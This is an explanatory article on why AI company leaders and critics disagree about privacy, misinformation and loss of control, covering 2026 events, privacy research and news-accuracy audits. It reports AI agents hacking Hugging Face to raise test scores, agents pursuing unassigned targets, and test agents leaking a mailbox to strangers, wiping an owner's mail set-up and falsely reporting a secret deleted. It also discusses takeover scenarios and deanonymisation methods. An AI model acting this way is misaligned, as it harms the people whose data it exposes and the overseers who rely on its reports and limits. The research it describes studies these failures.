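# Why AI company leaders and their critics disagree about privacy, misinformation and loss of control

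## The dispute and who takes part in it

Since 2023, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly warned that the technology they build could escape human control, and some say it could cause human extinction. Researchers, campaigners and officials criticize them for different reasons. Some think the danger is imaginary or badly exaggerated. Some say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as exposing private information or increasing the amount of false content. Others share the leaders' fear and accuse them of doing too little about it. The participants disagree about which harms are near, which are serious, and which should be dealt with first by governments.

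### The exchange of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent about three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at its rival Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and nobody has built it. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Unease had been growing since July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By the end of July, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI firms had asked the US government to back international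 efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced work, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

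Anthropic's chief executive answered on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the July attack, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. His plan, which does not call for a halt to training, has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to allow whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

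Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within days and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Two other executives disagreed, according to a Reuters round-up published by TimesLIVE. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, whose main business is making the chips most AI companies depend on, put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero and saw no need for new regulation.

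Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, rejected the terms of the whole discussion. On 29 September, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and others signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Two days later, in remarks quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused executives of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable products. She called the result regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. She also told CNN that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from existing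 problems such as algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*.

### The harms and the technical terms

A privacy violation occurs when an AI system, or someone using one, collects, infers or reveals information about people in ways they have not agreed to and would not reasonably expect. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. When the deception is deliberate, it is also called disinformation. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, who cannot reliably stop or correct them. Its extreme result would be human extinction, the standard example of an existential risk. That term also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

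Loss of control became a practical worry with the arrival of AI agents. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent receives a goal and keeps working towards it. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a piece of code, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses what to do next. This cycle can run for many steps without anyone approving each one. How much an agent can affect depends on its tools, which may include a browser, a code runner or an email account. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI regulation, told Democracy Now! that such systems have goals "that they can actively go out and pursue in the world".

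Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Because developers cannot write their intentions directly into a model, they train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well. The score is only a stand-in for what they want, so an agent may discover that cheating scores higher than doing the task honestly. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face for information that would raise their marks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Misalignment is more dangerous in an agent with tools than in a chatbot that only gives bad answers, because the agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

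Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. People at AI companies write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. If a model takes over some of this work and does it faster, its successor arrives sooner and can take over more. The fear is that capability then grows faster than anyone's ability to test and correct the systems. Amodei, referring to AI that helps human developers, says the process is starting across the industry. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* uses a stricter definition, an AI system that designs the next generation with little or no human help, and says that no such system exists. It is unknown whether AI that helps human developers will lead to a runaway process. Peter Slattery, an MIT research scientist who takes the danger seriously,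 said in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that there is "a lot of uncertainty about how feasible the recursive feedback loop is".

### Four groups

The people in this dispute fall roughly into four groups. One group, the leaders who warn, consists of heads of AI companies who publicly call loss of control or extinction a serious risk. Amodei and Altman are the clearest examples. Altman wrote as early as 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk also belongs to this group, as does Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company Alphabet, who said that Amodei's essay was right in its general direction but that the details needed work. The risks Amodei lists near the start of the essay are loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption.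 The list omits privacy and misinformation, which supports part of Gebru's complaint.

Some critics hold that extinction warnings mislead the public and that the damage AI is doing today deserves priority. Gebru took this position in an interview on 1 October. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who wrote the paper on large language models with Gebru, objected in September to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", a remark that appears in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. She argues that journalists treat people who build AI as the authorities on what it will do to society, whether those people are enthusiastic or terrified, and label everyone else sceptics.

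Sceptics of takeover doubt that AI will catastrophically escape human control, whatever they think of its other effects. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is among the best known, and Huang is probably the bluntest. On 10 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they need not worry about extinction by 2030 (Marcus, 2026).

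Critics who want stronger limits share the fear of extinction but think the companies are doing too little about it. Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September makes him one of them. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thinks agreements between American companies have become more feasible, but fears that stopping a global race may require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which would go well beyond Amodei's pacing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, is also among these critics. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, nevertheless said on 24 September in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that the company heads sincerely fear losing control of the technology, though he allowed that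 there was "a bunch of reason to be cynical about them".

Many people fit more than one description. Marcus doubts that AI will take over, but he insists that it is already causing harm, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, yet he found the account of how people at the two companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)", according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that misinformation is a serious risk but extinction is not a credible one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, works on people's experience of AI today and has not studied recursive self-improvement. She still sees sense in slowing down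 because developers in both areas decide too quickly to weigh the risks, as she explained in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*. Hindustan Times reported that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while maintaining that Anthropic was the most responsible of the companies.

Company leaders disagree among themselves about more than speed. In August Zuckerberg published a manifesto calling the fears overstated and saying that the greater danger was the concentration of control in a single company or government, according to Financial Express. Gebru also worries about concentrated power, but in companies like his. Huang wants governments to apply existing liability law before they write new laws, while Gebru says the companies are trying to escape existing liability law. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI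 division, shares Anthropic's concern with control but thinks Anthropic is making the problem worse by training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare. Business models also differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, developers who keep their models closed tend to favour a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to resist it.

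Governments are no more united. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, dismissed much of the doomsday talk but wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed calls for a pause. In China, the state-backed *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and the security minister warned that American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. These statements, all reported by TimesLIVE, make it hard to treat the dispute as one between industry and its regulators.

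### The letters of 2023

Most of these positions were already visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They cited AI-generated propaganda, the extreme automation of jobs and a loss of control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gebru and others called the letter sensationalist and said it promoted a science-fiction scenario over current problems. Yudkowsky thought it far too weak and wanted an indefinite pause. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No pause followed, and Amodei still thinks one would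 have made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time the company heads Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. The statement mentions no other harm from AI, whereas the March letter had included propaganda. Human Rights Watch and others answered that scientists should attend to known risks before speculative ones, and Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from people who had poured billions of dollars into AI companies. Some commentators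 suspected that the statement was public relations or an attempt at regulatory capture. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent as well and that societies can manage several risks at once. The two concerns therefore do not contradict each other, but legislators with limited time still have to decide which comes first.

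### What "near-term" can mean

Critics often accuse AI company leaders of neglecting near-term harms to focus on distant ones. "Near-term" can refer to how soon a harm comes, how capable AI must be to cause it, or how certain it is. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, draws distinctions of this kind. A harm can be near in one sense and distant in another, so each of the three harms needs to be rated on all three scales. Loss of control needs two ratings, because an agent exceeding its task during a test is very different from an agent that nobody can shut down.

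| Harm | How soon | How capable the AI must be | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | Happening now | Systems in use today suffice | It occurs; its scale is in dispute |
| Misinformation | Happening now | Systems in use today suffice, as did those of 2023 | It occurs; how much AI adds is in dispute |
| Loss of control, limited | Happened in the summer of 2026 | Agents that can carry out long tasks | Companies have confirmed cases; their significance is in dispute |
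| Loss of control, severe | 6 to 12 months away on Amodei's estimate; far off or never for sceptics | Agents more capable than those of July 2026 and no better aligned | No agreed probability |

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He is forecasting what agents could do, and the damage would follow only if they were also as badly aligned as those of July and safeguards failed. Extinction is a separate forecast, and the people who fear it give later and less precise dates. Coxon speaks of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years.

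Some of these forecasts appear to conflict because they cover different periods. Huang's forecast of zero risk applies to 2030, so strictly speaking it is compatible with Hubinger's 10% over a decade, though Huang has also dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as nonsense. Coxon's warning does contradict Huang's forecast. Calculation can't settle the disagreement at present. According to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), there is no widely accepted estimate of when such a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on its likelihood. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets more media attention than its likelihood warrants.

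In 2023, "long-term" described severe loss of control well enough, because it looked distant, required systems that nobody had built and was highly uncertain. If Amodei is right, it is now close in time and AI systems are closer to having the capabilities it would require, but the uncertainty has shrunk much less. Amodei can therefore call severe loss of control near because it may come within a year, and Gebru can call discrimination and faulty products near because they are already hurting people, without contradicting each other.

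## How AI systems retain, infer and expose personal information

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI systems violate people's privacy. They disagree about how serious the violations are and who commits them, and the answers depend on what counts as privacy. Many people equate privacy with secrecy, so that information loses its protection once its owner publishes it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, challenge that idea because they can infer personal information from public remarks.

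### Privacy as a question of context

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed another test, called contextual integrity. People share information in settings that have rules, most of them unwritten. A patient who describes a symptom to her doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not her employer. In Nissenbaum's account, a privacy violation is a flow of information that breaks the rules of the setting where it was shared. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five details: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is passed on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

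Suppose a woman mentions on a public forum that she is always tired, has gone off coffee and spends every third Tuesday near a certain hospital. An insurer's AI system reads her posts and infers that she is having chemotherapy. She published every word herself, so there is no violation under a test based on secrecy. There is one under contextual integrity, because three of the five details it considers have changed. The recipient is an insurer, the information is now about her health, and the insurer uses it to set a price, whereas she was making conversation. Few people would object if a friend drew the same inference from her posts and offered her a lift.

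The contextual integrity test works best where people already agree on the rules, and nobody has had time to develop customs for a machine that can read everything a person has ever posted. It also works poorly when a system makes a mistake. If the woman is healthy and the insurer's system is wrong, no health information has reached anyone, yet she still pays more. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may make up attributes when they have little context to tell one person from another. The test also does not measure how bad a violation is, which matters in an argument about priorities.

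### What models memorise

A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and common facts. But if a passage appears many times, the model can learn to reproduce it word for word. Anyone who enters a suitable prompt may then get that passage back, including any names or phone numbers in it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that the amount of text people can extract grows with the size of the model and with how often the text recurs in training. It also describes how researchers got around the safeguards of commercial models and extracted large amounts of training text.

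*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measured how many email addresses a model would reveal from its training data. The researchers entered a prompt containing no personal information 5,000 times into GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 whose training data included the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, or about one for every 13 prompts. The researchers had to check the addresses against the training data because a model that has just written "send an email to" will nearly always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists.

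This result shows that memorisation happens, but it is weak evidence about how much harm it does today. The model is small and old, and the emails had been public since an American regulator released them in 2003. Email addresses are also among the less sensitive kinds of personal information. But most companies do not publish the training data of their current models, so outsiders cannot check those models in the same way.

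Memorised information is also hard to remove, because a model has no separate record for each person that a company could delete, as it could from a customer database. Staufer suggests treating personal data in a model as a recoverable link between a person, a property and a value, such as a name, "employer" and the name of a firm. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and to honour it a developer must first find out which of these links the model has learned.

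### Inferring traits and identities

Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, but a model can also infer personal details from whatever text someone gives it. In an example that Chen and colleagues repeat, a commuter complains in a blog post about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty junction, mentions a price rise for size 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can deduce that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne, a city known for hook turns. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy, as Staufer reports.

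An agent with a search tool can also identify people by combining sources. Chen and colleagues describe a student who posts a picture of a conference acceptance email, with the name covered, and says it is for their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors' names and affiliations. Together these details can identify the student, although no single source does.

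Chen and colleagues measured the danger by building an agent that starts from little more than a person's name and employer or university and assembles a profile from public pages. More than 90% of the facts it collected were accurate, and each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. Much of the information came from organisations that meant no harm, such as a university that names its scholarship winners in a newsletter. This is close to a textbook violation of contextual integrity, because the university published the names to celebrate the students and a stranger can now use them for harassment or tailored fraud.

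In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify the person behind an anonymous account. A model first turns the account's posts into a list of clues about the writer's career, interests and background. An agent then searches the web for people who fit, compares the evidence and either names someone or gives no name. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and gave the wrong name for 25, so when it named someone it was right about nine times in ten. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

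The researchers acknowledge that people who link an account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. They expect a lower success rate in practice but argue that the share of wrong guesses should not rise much. That second claim holds only if the person is somewhere in the data being searched. The researchers explain elsewhere in the paper that a guess is much more likely to be false when most accounts have no match.

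A smaller test avoided the selection problem. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 of the interviews and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, though they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain. Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about surveillance, had believed the redactions were sufficient, or at least acceptable.

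The researchers also compared their approach with an older statistical technique that others had used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. They tested both on finding the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 active accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts, while the older technique found 0.1%. People who wrote more were easier to find. In a separate test on Reddit, the system had to match two sets of posts by the same person using only opinions about films. At a setting where 90% of its answers were right, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

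Lermen and colleagues point out that a good investigator would notice the same clues as an AI system, but that AI lowers the cost of identifying someone. An anonymous critic of an employer used to be fairly safe because nobody would spend days identifying her. If the search costs $4, she loses that protection. The marginal risk of AI, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do, is therefore large here even though the method is old.

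### Conversations that companies keep

Most people who use a chatbot give it information directly. The text goes to the company's servers because the model runs there, and the company usually stores it for some time to keep a history for the user and to look for abuse. It may then train its next model on some of these conversations, which the model might memorise, or use them to work out what the person might buy.

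Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six companies appeared to train models on users' chats unless the user opted out, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. Business customers generally get stricter privacy terms. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until August 2025, when it asked consumers whether to allow it, with the switch already set to yes. For people who left it on, the storage period rose from 30 days to as much as five years.

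Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. People can avoid this only by not using the assistant. Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising.

Deleting a conversation does not always erase it. In May 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. Information from public posts can also remain available after the posts are gone. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social platforms with built-in AI features and found that half openly use people's posts as material for those features. They also documented cases in which AI search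 tools kept showing personal details, including phone numbers, after the original post had gone. When they reported the problems to the platforms, only one said it intended to act.

A company's policies show outsiders what it allows itself to do, but not what happened to any particular conversation. Outsiders also cannot count how many people have suffered as a result. This is one reason the scale of the harm is so hard to establish, and only the companies could determine it.

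### Agents with access to mail and files

A chatbot can leak what its user typed or what it learned in training, while an agent with access to an email account can leak everything in the account, including messages from people who have never used AI. The agent needs that access to be useful, but it then reads messages from strangers and has to distinguish its owner's instructions from everyone else's. Current models process both as text and do not reliably tell them apart.

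Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One researcher invented an urgent problem and asked an agent he did not own for a list of recent emails. The agent produced a file with the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine emails that were also unrelated to him.

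In another case, a fictional owner's mailbox contained an invented American social security number, bank details and medical information. The agent did not give out the social security number when someone asked for it directly, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything unredacted. The rule against revealing the number evidently did not cover forwarding an email that contained it. In terms of contextual integrity, the agent reacted to the type of information but overlooked who would receive it.

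An agent can also fail while trying to keep a secret. In one case, a researcher told an agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so after several exchanges and two confirmations it wiped its local email set-up, which left its owner without a working mail system. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The next day, the agent published a post about the incident.

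These cases do not show how often agents leak data, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, used experimental software, and placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. Some attempts to manipulate the agents failed. But in the set-ups studied, a stranger could persuade an agent to hand over the contents of a mailbox, which matters to anyone who connects an agent to their own.

### Fake intimate images

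Some of the worst privacy violations need no confidential data. An image model can keep the face from an ordinary photograph and replace the rest, so that the person appears naked or in a sexual pose. A convincing fake used to require skill and time, but these tools can make one from a photograph and a one-sentence prompt.

The largest documented case involves Musk's own company. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, many of them women who had posted the pictures themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group did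 not examine the requests behind the images, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented or how many of the original photographs were already revealing. X restricted the feature in January 2026 after an international outcry.

Contextual integrity explains only part of what is wrong here. Someone who posts a holiday picture for her friends has not agreed to let a stranger make another image from it, so the stranger's use breaks the rules under which she shared it. The finished image, however, reveals nothing true about her. It hurts her because other people look at it and pass it around, even if they all know it is fake. Misinformation, by contrast, works by deceiving its audience. The case also strengthens the critics' argument in the wider dispute, because Musk has warned of extinction for years while his company's chatbot was doing this to living people.

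### What it costs to read everyone's messages

States have always been able to watch a few people closely, but watching everyone was harder because somebody had to read what the state collected. A rough calculation shows how much easier language models make it.

Take a city of one million people who each send 100 messages a day. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and a message of 50 tokens is about three short sentences. The city then produces 5 billion tokens a day:

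1,000,000 people × 100 messages × 50 tokens = 5,000,000,000 tokens

When OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, in August 2025, it charged 5 cents per million input tokens. At that price, reading every message in the city once costs $250 a day, or about 9 cents per person per year. Using a model 20 times as expensive costs $5,000 a day, which is still little for a government.

The figure covers only reading the messages, not the model's replies, the instructions sent with each batch, or any photographs and voice recordings. Obtaining the messages could cost far more than reading them, particularly where end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read the text. Errors also add to the cost. If the model wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day, it produces a thousand false suspects a day, and somebody has to question them or decide to leave them alone.

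An agent could do some of that follow-up. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, a closer look at the thousand people flagged would cost $1,000 to $4,000, while a closer look at the whole city would cost $1 million to $4 million. A government could therefore read everything cheaply and save the expensive searches for the people it flagged. This estimate shows only what a state could afford and is not evidence that any state is doing it.

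Amodei treats this prospect as one of the gravest risks of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he describes "powerful AI" as a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to The Decoder, the essay lists four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: AI surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers. Amodei says democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He also says he does not mean to present anything in the essay as certain or even likely. The calculation above suggests that he could have been less cautious about surveillance, since sorting messages requires only a small 2025 model rather than powerful AI.

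### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's position soon drew Anthropic into a damaging dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give up either exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

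The disagreement about surveillance was over the word "lawful". Amodei wrote that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In his view, such surveillance is legal only because legislators have not caught up with the technology, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. But Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the exception he defended would not protect people abroad whose messages American agencies collect.

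The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude the company from defence contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

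In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", whereas the one in the California case is about adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public advocacy.

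Lin's injunction still stands, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported it a week later. They argued that developers will not set limits on the use of their models if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

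The case is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about domestic surveillance, since he accepted losing government business over it. But the judges are considering when the government may exclude a supplier, and their ruling will not decide what surveillance Americans should tolerate. Whichever side wins, agencies will still be able to buy the records Amodei described unless Congress stops them.

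### Companies and governments as recipients

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, has argued for years that modern AI grew out of the business of collecting personal data to sell advertising, and that it gives companies a reason to collect more. In March 2025, at the South by Southwest conference in Texas, she warned that an AI agent that finds a concert, books tickets and tells your friends would need your browser, payment details, calendar and messages. She said this amounts to nearly unlimited access to a person's device. Signal has a stake in the argument, because encryption is of little use if an agent reads each message after the phone has decrypted it. But the experiments by Shapira and colleagues support her concern about access.

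The heads of the companies that collect personal data talk about it differently. Altman said in a July 2025 interview that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer, and that a court could make OpenAI hand over the conversations. He wanted the law to protect these conversations, which would keep them from courts and opposing lawyers, but OpenAI would still hold them. Zuckerberg presents AI's intimate knowledge of its users as the product's appeal. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published the same month, he described AI that knows its users deeply and glasses that see and hear what their wearers do.

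The companies reply to critics like Whittaker that users agree to the terms and can change their settings, and that real conversations help make models better and safer. OpenAI, which announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, says it does not sell data to advertisers or let them see conversations. The companies' reply is a serious one by the standard of contextual integrity, because a company breaks no rule by learning from someone's chats if she knowingly gave it permission.

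The argument that users consent is weaker when people do not know what they have agreed to, and a setting that is on by default is poor evidence that they do. The argument also fails for other people whose information is collected. A man who asks a chatbot how to support his sister after her diagnosis cannot accept the terms on her behalf. The same applies to people whose emails are in a mailbox that an AI agent can read, and to people who walk past someone wearing Meta's smart glasses.

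Amodei and Whittaker mean much the same thing by privacy. Both worry about systems that combine harmless pieces of information into a detailed profile of a person, for purposes that person never accepted. Amodei sees the main danger in a government having that profile, since it can arrest people, while Whittaker sees it in a company that millions depend on every day. In practice the two dangers are hard to separate. Private companies first gathered the records that Amodei worries about the government buying, and a judge has already required OpenAI to keep conversations its users wanted deleted. Collecting less data would protect people from both governments and companies, whereas a ban on domestic mass surveillance would leave all that data available to the next government that changes the rules.

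## How much AI adds to misinformation and persuasion

People spread lies about political candidates long before software could write them, so even a striking example of an AI-made falsehood does not show that AI has made misinformation worse. The useful measure is again marginal risk, which researchers estimate by comparing the harm that happens with AI to the harm that would have happened without it. If a campaign clones a politician's voice instead of hiring an impersonator and fools the same number of voters, the marginal risk is close to zero, although the voters still believe something false. Marginal risk can be negative if people get better answers from a chatbot than they would have got from a search engine.

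In this dispute, "misinformation" covers four problems, and AI adds a different amount to each. A chatbot can give a wrong answer that nobody intended. Someone can use AI to fabricate a picture, recording or video, as a joke or as a fraud. Whoever deploys a model can instruct it to change a person's mind in conversation, and it may use true statements as well as false ones. One operator can run many fake personas that all push the same message.

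### Wrong answers about the news

A language model writes text that is probable in its context, and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one. A search tool helps, but the model can still misread a page, use an outdated one or credit a claim to the wrong source.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit of such mistakes. Journalists checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain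 an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

The 45% includes answers with bad sourcing as well as those with invented facts, so the 20% is a better guide to how often a reader would come away misinformed. Neither figure measures marginal risk, which depends on what the reader would have found elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that compares chatbots with what readers would otherwise find. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot tested on that question pointed out the mistake.

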